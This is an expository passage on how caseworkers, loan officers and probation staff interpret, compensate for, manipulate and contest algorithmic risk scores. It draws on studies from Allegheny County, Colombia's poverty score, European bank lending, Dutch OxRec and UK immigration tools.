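Workers looked up criminal records themselves, and several mistakenly assumed that the tool counted them too, which could have distorted decisions. A worker who thinks that an old conviction produced a high score may wrongly discount the score. Another may leave a recent, serious conviction out of their own estimate of risk, believing that the score already covers it.

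A list of the record types the score uses would prevent both errors, just as a list of factors helped participants in the demand-forecasting experiments. Training had covered much of this information, but workers did not remember it, which is a reason to keep the list on the screen.

The belief about alcohol is harder to check. Workers often discounted a parent's drinking unless it put the child at risk, and suspected that the formula did not make this distinction. When one family's score seemed too high, they attributed this to "the alcohol". They could have been right, but the lasso may equally have given the relevant factors little or no weight. Seeing the weights, or each factor's contribution to that family's score, would resolve the question, but seeing only a list of factors would not.

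Transcripts can record such reasoning as it happens, whereas interviews depend on memory. But transcripts don't show whether the teams that rejected a score were right. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because it thought the family's problems were in the past and had already been investigated. That may have been a sensible use of context or a dangerous excuse, and only later information about the child could help determine which. Eiermann and colleagues add that they studied one county soon after it introduced the tool, and that workers knew the researchers were recording them.

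### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how workers respond when a score is definitely wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One model estimates the risk that a child will be placed outside the home, and a second estimates the risk of another report. Each model scores every child in the report from 1 to 20, and the screen shows the highest of these scores. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

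The fault sometimes made the live database return a zero for inputs that should have had another value, so the tool could treat a family with a record as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the corrected records. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced. They excluded reports that the law required the agency to investigate and those linked to an open investigation, because workers had no choice about them.

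Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Where they were wrong, workers' decisions fitted the correct score better than the one on the screen:

| Reports that workers saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

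The first figure includes the wrongly labelled reports, so the investigation rates for correctly and wrongly labelled reports differ by more than 9 percentage points. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, workers would have investigated 68% of the correctly labelled reports, and the difference would be 11 points.

Workers compensated more clearly for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. When a report should have had the mandatory label, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only at the top of the scale. Workers investigated more than half of the reports that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory, though some of these may have deserved an investigation for other reasons.

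The workers did take the tool into account. After its introduction, the agency still investigated about 45% of reports, but chose different ones. Among reports whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share it investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### Why workers could compensate without the weights

The Allegheny tool did not show workers its weights or inputs. But the workers had heard or read the allegation, and they could look up the family's history in the agency's data system, which still held the correct records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff who have always had a score would do as well.

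Workers may not have noticed the fault. A worker who has read about a family's earlier referrals may judge the risk to be higher than the score suggests, without suspecting that the score omits those referrals. The Allegheny data do not show whether workers recognised wrong scores or gave the score limited influence and relied on accurate records. Either habit would have protected some children from the fault.

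There is some evidence that these decisions were good. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the agency provided services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. A social worker who had visited the family decided whether to provide services, so this is a better test than agreement with the corrected score. It is not fully independent, because the social worker may have relied on the same records as the screener.

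The Allegheny results do not necessarily conflict with the apartment-price experiments, in which visible weights made people less likely to correct an inflated prediction, because the errors were of different kinds. The apartment formula had correct inputs but used a weight that did not suit an unusual home. The Allegheny tool had false inputs, and workers had a separate source that contained the true ones. Because no Allegheny workers saw the weights, the results show that people can compensate for errors without seeing the weights, but not whether seeing the weights would have helped or harmed them.

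Displaying the inputs might have helped in Allegheny, because a worker who saw "earlier referrals: 0" for a family with a thick file could have reported the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility, but also note that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped consulting the original records. That risk is serious because consulting those records had protected them from the error.

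### Beliefs about a tool that workers know well

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the Allegheny agency about five years after it introduced the tool. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions.

The tool was still a source of tension, despite workers' experience with it. Their reliance on it depended partly on how they believed its abilities compared with their own, and also on context that the model lacked and pressure from the organisation. Workers in Allegheny, like those in Douglas County, therefore acted on their own theories about the tool. Observers can describe these theories, but they cannot establish from 13 people in one office how common each theory is or how many decisions it changes.

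Kawakami and colleagues also found that workers knew the score estimates a child's risk of later placement, whereas a screener has to decide whether the present allegation calls for an investigation. A vague report about a family with many past problems might receive a high score, while a credible report of a first injury might receive a low one. A worker who departs from the score in such cases is not underrelying on it, because an accurate estimate of placement risk may still be a poor guide to whether to investigate. Displaying the weights would not remove this mismatch, though it might make it easier to see.

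### Showing screeners the contributions

The Sibyl project tried to give screeners a better basis for their theories. Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a lasso model with 461 factors. The model scored the risk of removal from home within two years from 1 to 20, as the Douglas County tool does, so it was probably the same tool.

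The researchers first watched three teams work without the score. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each report, much of it listing factors that made abuse more likely (such as the child being very young) or less likely (such as a trusted adult in the child's life) and weighing them against each other. The teams then reviewed past reports with the score alone, and the researchers asked how they had used it.

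Zytek and colleagues built five displays and concluded that contributions were the most useful for this work. Contributions suit the teams' method because the teams also divide the facts into those that raise the risk and those that lower it. With contributions, the teams could also have answered the question about alcohol for a particular family, which they could not have done from a general list of factors.

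The resemblance could also lead screeners to read contributions as causes. For example, if families who receive a certain benefit have their children removed less often, a screener might wrongly conclude that the benefit keeps the child safe. Zytek and colleagues warn that explanations can introduce cognitive biases.

The researchers tested Sibyl with 12 non-experts and 13 experts and used the feedback to write design guidelines. Such studies are useful for learning what screeners understand and want to see, but they can't establish whether the display would lead screeners to send the right reports for investigation more often. One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, had also helped develop the county's model, which gave the project unusual access but makes an independent test more desirable.

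### A score that caseworkers never see

New York City's Administration for Children's Services has used an algorithm since 2018 to estimate the risk that a child will be severely harmed. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that the agency does not tell caseworkers, families or their lawyers when the algorithm flags a case. The article is based on an internal audit that reporters obtained through a public records request.

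The formula has 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number and length of calls about the child. The agency developed it from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm. The score helps select the 200 or 300 cases that senior specialists review each month. A specialist may then direct the investigators to interview relatives or consult a clinical expert.

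One argument for keeping the flag from caseworkers is that they might take it as strong evidence against the family. Severe harm is so rare that, according to the audit, the algorithm's predictions about hundreds of cases are more likely to be wrong than right. That can be acceptable in a list of cases for a second look, especially since the audit found the algorithm more accurate than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a case involved a child under one year old.

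Secrecy does not remove this danger. A caseworker who receives extra instructions from a specialist may assume that the specialist has noticed something new. If the case came up for review because of the mother's age and past calls, which the caseworker already knew about, the caseworker would be counting those facts twice. The caseworker also has no reason to look for a false input. The Markup does not report that this has happened, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone on the case to discover.

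According to the audit, variables such as geography may also act as partial proxies for race. Caseworkers who know a neighbourhood might be able to judge what an address indicates about a family, but they cannot correct for a factor if they do not know the score includes it. The agency now uses six algorithms, according to a critical article in Defector.

In Kentucky, child welfare workers can see the whole rule for deciding which reports to investigate. They tick the specific kinds of maltreatment that a report describes, and one tick is enough to send it for investigation, according to the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services' *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, an October 2026 memorandum from the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, sets out a preliminary decision, a stage for "consultative decisions" and a final decision.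 Even a full count of the decisions that change between the first and last stages would not show how staff respond to weights, because the checklist has none.

### Whether children were better off

New York's agency told The Markup that it had not studied how the extra reviews affect case outcomes, and that an experiment was not feasible. Severe harm may be too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size, but researchers elsewhere have randomised access to a score and measured other outcomes. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills describe a field experiment with 4,681 reported families. Teams could consult an algorithm, in addition to their usual information, for a randomly chosen set of the families.

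Grimon and Mills found that access to the algorithm improved children's wellbeing, with suggestive evidence that it also reduced disparities between groups of children. The Douglas County transcripts are therefore not enough to conclude that scores make no difference. A score that changes few decisions can still help if those decisions concern the children at greatest risk, and workers may use it without mentioning it aloud. The experiment compared access with no access, so it does not show whether displaying the weights would have increased the benefit.

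Eiermann (2024) found less benefit in a study of more than a million investigations in 121 American counties. Counties that adopted such tools did not have fewer later confirmations of maltreatment, and the effects varied from county to county. The study was not a randomised trial, and its measure is harder to interpret because confirmations count only the maltreatment that agencies find. A tool that directs investigators to the right families could prevent some harm and uncover more of the rest, leaving the number of confirmations unchanged.

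## Operators who change the inputs to change the score

The child welfare scores in Colorado and Allegheny County drew on existing records, so the screeners who read a score had not entered the facts behind it. In many other organisations, the operator who reads the score also enters the facts. An operator who knows how much each fact affects the score can choose answers that produce the score they want.

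### One point short of the cut-off

Suppose the court with the invented points score adds a fourth factor, 1 point for having no stable address, and requires everyone with 3 points or more to report to a supervisor each week. A member of staff decides after a short interview whether a defendant's address is stable. If the defendant is sleeping on a friend's sofa, either answer is defensible. The address is therefore a soft input, unlike a pending charge, which anyone can check in the court's records.

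| Defendant's other facts | Points with a stable address | Points without one | Does the answer affect supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No |
| Under 23 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Pending charge | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Earlier missed date | 3 | 4 | No |
| All three | 6 | 7 | No |

For most of these people, a staff member who thinks weekly reporting is too harsh gains nothing by giving a more generous answer than the facts support. For the defendant with a pending charge, one such answer removes the supervision. Staff who have the weights can see this before filling in the form. Without the weights, they may not know which answer to change or whether one change will be enough.

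This kind of adjustment shows up in the records. If staff judged addresses without regard to the score, they would count a friend's sofa as a stable address about equally often for all defendants. If they do so mainly when it keeps a defendant at 2 points instead of 3, the court will have too many defendants with exactly 2 points and too few with 3.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began allocating social benefits by a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score measured need instead of risk, but like many risk scores it was a weighted sum of recorded facts, here about a family's housing, utilities, education and demographics, including income. City families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed the families and processed the answers with a program from the central government. Some time after July 1997, municipal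 officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, collected between 1994 and 2003. Up to 1997, they found no reliable jump in the number of people at the cut-off score. From 1998, clearly more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew in the following years.

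To see why such a gap points to manipulation, suppose that 1,000 families have each of the scores from 45 to 50. If officials move 300 families from each of 48, 49 and 50 to the three scores below, there will be 1,300 families at each score from 45 to 47 and 700 at each score from 48 to 50. A recession would push some families from 48 to 47, but it would also push others from 49 to 48 and from 50 to 49, so the counts would still change gradually from one score to the next.

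Camacho and Conover checked several explanations other than manipulation. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and the number of combinations that lead to each score does not jump at 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no benefits at stake, also show no jump. Municipalities had not moved on to poorer neighbourhoods in later years either.

When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched, so whoever was cheating had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the total. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off,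 compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey. Most of the 415,000 (91%) were interviewed after 1997. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed.

The records do not show who changed the answers. Families could have lied and interviewers could have helped them, but 45,000 identical forms suggest that someone higher up was involved. The jump was also larger where mayoral elections were close, but only in the six months before an election, which suggests that politicians were trading benefits for votes.

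It is harder to say how much the formula itself contributed, because it reached municipalities across the country at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Families were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave politicians more reason to supply low scores. The timing is still striking, because municipal staff had run the scoring program for years and could have experimented with it earlier.

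### Loan officers who tried again

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies loan officers at a large European bank who could not override a rejection but could change an application's inputs and score it again. The bank rated applicants for consumer loans from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using facts such as income, debts and credit history. In January 2009, it tightened the worst rating it would accept from 14 to 11. Officers earned a fee for each loan whether or not the borrower repaid. Getting a loan accepted was worth about 20 times as much to them as improving its rating by one step.

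The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. Officers generally did not know that one risk-management system stored every attempt. That system held 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications, made by 5,634 officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

| Rating at the first attempt | Average attempts in 2008 (cut-off 14) | Average attempts from 2009 (cut-off 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
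| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Officers made the most scoring attempts on applications that had narrowly failed. A first rating of 12 was a pass in 2008 but a narrow fail from 2009, and the average number of attempts for applicants with that rating rose by 0.83. About 16% of all applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt.

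One officer entered a request for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and got a rating of 12. Raising the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950 made no difference. Cutting the debts to €10,000 improved the rating to 11, which was enough. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, failed again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan, 13 minutes after the first attempt.

Repeated attempts could also be honest corrections of typing errors. To distinguish the two, Berg and colleagues compared loans that had the same final rating but had taken different numbers of attempts. If the extra attempts had only corrected errors, these loans should have defaulted equally often. If loan officers had used the extra attempts to hide debts, the borrowers with more attempts were riskier than their final rating implied and should have defaulted more often.

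| Loans accepted exactly at the cut-off | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 14, in 2008 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Rating 11, from 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

At better ratings, where officers had no need to adjust anything, the number of attempts made no significant difference. Across all loans, one standard deviation more attempts (2.63 instead of 1) was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 2.5%. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version of the study, puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of its return on equity.

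The records show what the officers entered but not what they knew about the formula. The officer who tried €10,000, €19,000 and €10,000 again seems to have been searching for a value that would pass. Among loans with the same number of attempts, those from more experienced officers defaulted more often. Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that these officers needed fewer tries to reach the rating they wanted.

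Hiding the weights is therefore a weak defence if the operator can run the score as often as they like. With the invented log-odds score, an operator could enter a case with no factors and see 12%, then add a pending charge and see 23%. The difference in log-odds is about 0.8, which is the weight of a pending charge. Two more runs would reveal the other weights. The bank's 24 rating steps gave officers less precise feedback, but the officers only had to find a change that was large enough.

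### Private information or gaming

An operator may also enter a false input for a good reason. Suppose a loan officer knows that a customer's brother has agreed to take over one of her debts, but the form has no field for this. Leaving out the debt makes the record false but may make the rating more accurate. Loan officers seem to have useful knowledge of this kind. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of credit union lending, found that loans went bad less often when a measure of officers' soft information was higher.

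Officers at the European bank were probably not adding real information in most of the changes they made. If they had been, the change between the first and last rating should have helped to predict default, but Berg and colleagues found that only the first rating did. Loans also defaulted more often when officers spent less time on each attempt, whereas checking a new fact would probably take more time.

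Private information should sometimes count against an applicant too. Yet applications that failed at first improved by about 0.6 rating steps on average, while those that passed at first hardly changed. Only 0.4% of these later fell below the cut-off. This comparison is less conclusive than the defaults, because an officer, honest or not, has little reason to revisit an application that has passed.

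Private knowledge cannot explain why 45,000 people in Colombia gave identical answers, but it may explain some of the other changes. A local official could have lowered the score of a family that was clearly poor but owned things that raised its score. Camacho and Conover accept that changes that helped people in real need would have been beneficial. They had no later outcome, comparable to a loan default, from which to tell how many of the three million were in that position.

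Even a well-meant false input misleads the next person who uses the record. A supervisor who also knows about the brother's promise may adjust for it again, because nothing in the file shows that the officer already has.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

An agency can restrict the score to inputs that someone can verify. At the European bank, the changes associated with more defaults were cuts to recorded debts and living costs, which an officer could make by leaving something out. Raising recorded income or assets required a document. This suggests that requiring documents limited manipulation, even though the bank checked only a random sample of them afterwards. The Public Safety Assessment goes further by using only age, the current charge and the criminal record, which leaves staff little to adjust. But a score without soft inputs also omits more of what the operator privately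 knows, leaving the operator to add it.

Agencies can also log every change. The European bank's log let researchers see the manipulation but did not deter it, because officers did not know about the log and the bank rarely used it. If officers knew that their attempts were being counted, they might use the weights, which would make it easy to work out the necessary answers before entering anything. The number of attempts would then reveal little, but a jump in the number of final scores at the cut-off would still reveal the manipulation.

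Some organisations have one person enter the facts and another decide. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, analysed 76,372 mortgage applications at a large European bank where risky applications needed a risk manager's approval. The risk manager received a fixed salary and could read the documents, while the loan officer earned more by lending more. From May 2009, among loans for 90–100% of a property's value, a rating of 6 required approval and a rating of 5 did not. Although 6 was the worse rating, 2.5% of the loans rated 6 defaulted within two years, against 4.4% of those rated 5. Berg estimates that review more than halved defaults.

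Some officers might have altered inputs to avoid the review, so Berg repeated the analysis using the first values they entered. The estimated reduction fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The study measures the total benefit of a second opinion, and catching manipulated inputs may have been a small part of that benefit.

Requiring a colleague's approval worked less well when the inputs were matters of opinion. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studied 10,568 ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. Loan officers answered seven questions about each firm's management and prospects on a scale from below average to above average, and a formula combined these answers with the firm's accounts. When a colleague had to approve the rating, officers proposed ratings about 0.2 steps higher on an eight-step scale, equivalent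 to raising one client in five by a full step. The approval did not make the ratings more informative. Most of this comparison is between banks that differed in other ways, and at the one bank with many ratings both with and without approval, the estimate was smaller and uncertain.

Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust ways to detect false inputs. It could also help to make the consequence change gradually with the score instead of abruptly at a cut-off, though no bank in these studies tried this. A single point would then matter less.

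From 2003, Colombia used a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. According to Camacho and Conover, a later study by Bottia and two co-authors still found individuals manipulating the new system. Secrecy also prevents honest staff from using the weights to judge how much an error matters. An agency could instead require operators to enter all the inputs before they see the score and to give a reason for any later change, which would still let them correct real mistakes.

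The remaining remedy is an open override, which lets operators use what they know honestly. The European bank's officers had no override for consumer loans. The Swiss officers could override any rating if they filed their reasons, but for clients whose ratings depended most on soft answers, they inflated those answers far more than they used overrides. Their colleagues reversed about one override in six but seldom corrected a rating raised by inflated answers. An agency that wants its staff to disclose what they know therefore has to check soft answers at least as closely as overrides.

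## Ways for an operator to contest a score

To contest a score, an operator challenges its inputs, omissions or formula, and someone must respond. An open override only lets the operator decide one case differently. The score stays the same, so if a clerk's mistake produced it, the mistake remains in the record for the next person who opens the file. If an agency offers only an override box, staff can work around a bad score, but the override doesn't make anyone responsible for fixing it.

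An operator who disagrees with a score can do five things about it:

| What the operator does | What the operator must see | Time and authority | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong input and recomputes the score | The inputs, and a file to check them against | Minutes, if the operator may change the record | Whoever keeps the record |
| Adds a fact that the score omits | The list of factors, and the weights if the fact changes what an input means | Minutes, within ordinary discretion | The operator, to whoever relies on the new estimate |
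| Departs from the recommendation in this case | The recommendation and the rule that produced it | Minutes to give a reason, sometimes a supervisor's approval | The operator, and any supervisor who approves |
| Asks for a second review | The inputs and the point in dispute | Hours or days of someone else's time | A colleague with the power to change the decision |
| Reports a fault in the formula | The weights, or enough scored cases to notice a pattern | Weeks or months, and no power to change the formula | The owner of the score and its developer |

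The times are rough guides. A screen that shows the inputs also names the factors, so it usually gives an operator enough to correct a record or add a missing fact. The weights are most useful for finding a fault in the formula. Suppose a programmer types the weight for an earlier missed date in the invented court score as 0.12 instead of 1.2. The 30-year-old with a pending charge and an earlier missed date then gets a risk of 25% instead of 50%. Checking the inputs against the file would not reveal the error, because they are all correct. An operator with the published weights can add −2.0, 0.8 and 1.2, get 0, and see that the screen should show 50%.

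Agencies should keep these routes separate, because using the wrong one can hide the problem. If an operator finds a false input and only overrides the recommendation, today's decision will be right, but the person being scored will receive the same false score at the next hearing. The agency will also count the clerical error as a difference of opinion in its override statistics.

### Which input to check first

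Operators rarely have time to verify every input, and the weights can tell them where to begin. Each row below takes the same 30-year-old, whose displayed risk is 50%, and supposes that one input is wrong:

| Input that is wrong | Correct log-odds | Correct risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed date: should be "no" | −1.2 | 23% | −27 points |
| Pending charge: should be "no" | −0.8 | 31% | −19 points |
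| Under 23: should be "yes" | 0.5 | 62% | +12 points |

The missed date is the most useful entry to check because an error there changes the estimated risk the most. Without the weights, the three inputs look equally important to an operator.

The decision rule can change the order. If the court requires weekly reporting at a risk of 25% or more, correcting a false missed date would end the reporting, but correcting a false pending charge would not, because the risk would still be 31%. At a threshold of 40%, either correction would end the reporting. Correcting an error in the person's age would not change the decision under either rule, because it would only raise the risk.

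How often each kind of record is wrong also matters. Suppose that one in 50 recorded missed dates is false, but one in 20 pending charges is, because the court is slow to enter dismissals. Checking the missed date would shift the estimate by about half a point on average (27 ÷ 50), and checking the pending charge by about one point (19 ÷ 20). The weights do not include these error rates, but an agency that logs its corrections can calculate them and give them to staff.

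Weights are also better than contributions for finding something that the record leaves out. Someone with none of the three factors on file has a risk of 12%. If contributions are measured against a reference person who also has none, they are all zero and give the operator no hint about what to look for. From the weights, the operator can see that an unrecorded missed date would raise the risk to 31%, an unrecorded pending charge to 23% and a wrong date of birth to 18%. Allegheny County's fault caused this kind of error by replacing some families' true inputs with zeros.

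Once the operator has found the mistake, the software should recompute the score and the recommendation. If the threshold is 40%, the corrected score of 23% leads to a recommendation against reporting, so the operator no longer has to override it. The same editing screen would also let staff alter inputs to get the result they want, so the log should record the old value, the new value and the document that justifies the change.

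### A faulty formula in Dutch probation

Faults in a formula are harder for an operator to find. Dutch probation staff, who advise prosecutors, courts and prisons, have used a score called OxRec since 2018. It uses 13 facts, such as age, sex and substance abuse, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. In 2023 and 2024 staff applied it more than 43,500 times a year. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the program code and concluded that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly.

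The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in custody, so prisoners' risks came out too low and everyone else's too high. A second fault classed people who had spent less than six months in custody as not detained, which happened to cancel the first fault and give them the right formula. In the calculation for general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The software also had no field for severe mental illness and treated everyone as free of it, although the tool's developers had included it as a factor that raises the risk.

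To measure the effect, the inspectorate calculated the score with and without these defects for all 2.9 million possible combinations of inputs:

| Risk category the software gave | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2, with some errors above 15 points in each direction. These figures cover possible cases, and a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Among people the service actually assessed, the share placed in the wrong category could be well above or below 21%. The finding that most errors were underestimates may not hold for them either, because severe mental illness is far more common in the simulation than in an ordinary caseload.

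The weights were already public, but Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that staff could not see them in the software. Anyone who calculated a few cases by hand from the published formula would probably have noticed that the percentages did not match, as would anyone who entered the same answers for a prisoner and a person at liberty and saw that the prisoner had the lower risk. But if the software had displayed its own weights, staff would have seen 0.512 for drug problems, and nobody would have suspected that figure without comparing it with the original publication. Checking software is a job for testers, and the inspectorate recommends verifying the code again after every change.

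The missing field for mental illness is different because staff could have adjusted for it case by case. A probation officer who knew that the score left out a client's psychosis could have raised the estimate, but one who had read about the original tool would have had reason to believe that the score already included it. A published list of factors can mislead staff if it describes the original design rather than the version the agency uses.

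Probation staff do see the points behind three other scores, which they use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Their final judgement agreed with those scores in 82.1% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec. This comparison doesn't show that the visible points caused the difference, because the tools, the offences and perhaps the staff differ too.

People who find a fault in a tool also need someone to report it to. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in a Dutch law journal that OxRec's use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score shifted the predicted chance by only 0 to 2% on average. An effect that small is a reason to drop the factor, because the tool would lose little accuracy. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that in the following five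 years the service took no steps to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. No single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, knowledge of them was spread across three organisations, and advice on maintaining them was ad hoc.

The service responded faster to an inspectorate than to a professor. The inspectorate informed the service's board in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026 and planned to reinstate it after a full check of the software. Until then, staff would rely on their own structured assessment, checked by a second person or reviewed by colleagues.

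### Permission to adjust a forecast

Operators may also want some control over a score that has nothing wrong with it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked participants to forecast students' standardised test results. Participants could earn more for accurate forecasts and chose whether to use an imperfect algorithm's predictions. Many refused when they couldn't change the predictions. Participants who could adjust them slightly were much more willing to use them, and forecast better as a result, because the algorithm was usually more accurate than they were.

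Participants who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the algorithm about as readily as those who could move it by 10. Dietvorst and his co-authors conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and had a higher opinion of the algorithm than those who could not.

Letting staff adjust a score by a small margin is almost useless as a way of contesting it, though it looks like an easy remedy for an agency whose staff ignore a good score. In the court example, the clerk's mistake raises the risk from 23% to 50%, and a permitted adjustment of 10 points would still leave it at 40%. Staff might be content with the margin anyway, so the agency could not infer from their satisfaction that they were able to correct a serious error.

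A Dutch probation training podcast discussed what staff should do if they considered a risk medium but the OxRec rating was low. It said they could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the medium band and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. Being close to a boundary is a reason to rely less on the label, but it is a poor test of whether the score is wrong, because the largest errors can put a person far from the boundary.

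### Judging before seeing the advice

Judging first may have removed the harm from visible weights in the apartment-price experiments, and several other studies have tested this order directly.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online participants to choose how to replace an ingredient to make a meal lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. These last three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance compared with showing the explained suggestion immediately, but did not eliminate it.

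Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an agency that chooses its screens by staff preference could choose the one that makes staff least careful. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a compulsory pause may be less effective for staff who don't, even though they may need it more.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) is closer to risk assessment. In two experiments, participants judged a series of defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support made their judgements less accurate, especially when they received it before giving their own view rather than afterwards.

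In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

Judging before seeing the advice seems to make people hold on to their own view, which helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right. Whether it helps overall depends on the quality of the score, as with the break-even error rate for medical explanations. A study of 19 people cannot settle the size of the loss of second opinions, but its direction worries me more, because writing down a first answer may make people feel they have already done the checking.

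OxRec had the opposite weakness in the Dutch workflow, because the software asked staff for their final judgement immediately after showing them the score. Staff first gathered information about work, housing and attitude, and had probably formed a view by the time they filled in OxRec as the last step. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calls the resulting risk anchoring. Five staff members it interviewed gave mixed accounts. Some gave the score as much weight as their own assessment and let it settle doubtful cases, while others insisted that they still had to justify their conclusion in full and could depart from the score.

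The software could prompt the operator to enter a verdict, or at least note anything unusual about the case, before it displays the OxRec score, and allow a revision afterwards. This would require one extra entry.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The effort needed to contest a recommendation can matter as much as the right to contest it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection.

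The training documents mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for European Union citizens who want to stay in Britain. EIN, an immigration law information service, cites a Guardian report that officials who reject a recommendation must both write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons.

The Home Office disputes what this implies. In a statement quoted by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, it says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. It describes IPIC as a set of business rules that return cases in order of priority, without profiling, which would make it a recommendation tool and not a risk score in the strict sense. But having no targets does not remove the difference in effort, which the Home Office does not deny in its statement.

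A simple calculation shows how such a difference could change decisions. Let q be an official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, V the value of deciding correctly, and c the effort of writing a reason, measured on the same scale as V. Accepting is worth (1 − q) × V on average, and rejecting is worth q × V − c. The official therefore rejects only if:

q > 1/2 + c / (2V)

If rejecting a recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it, the official rejects whatever is more likely wrong than right. If writing a reason for rejecting takes effort equal to two-fifths of the value of a correct decision, the official needs to be 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong, and so accepts one with a 60% chance of being wrong. If the effort equals the value of a correct decision, the official gains nothing by rejecting even a recommendation that is certain to be wrong. Requiring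 the same kind of reason for both choices would remove the difference in effort and return the threshold to 50%.

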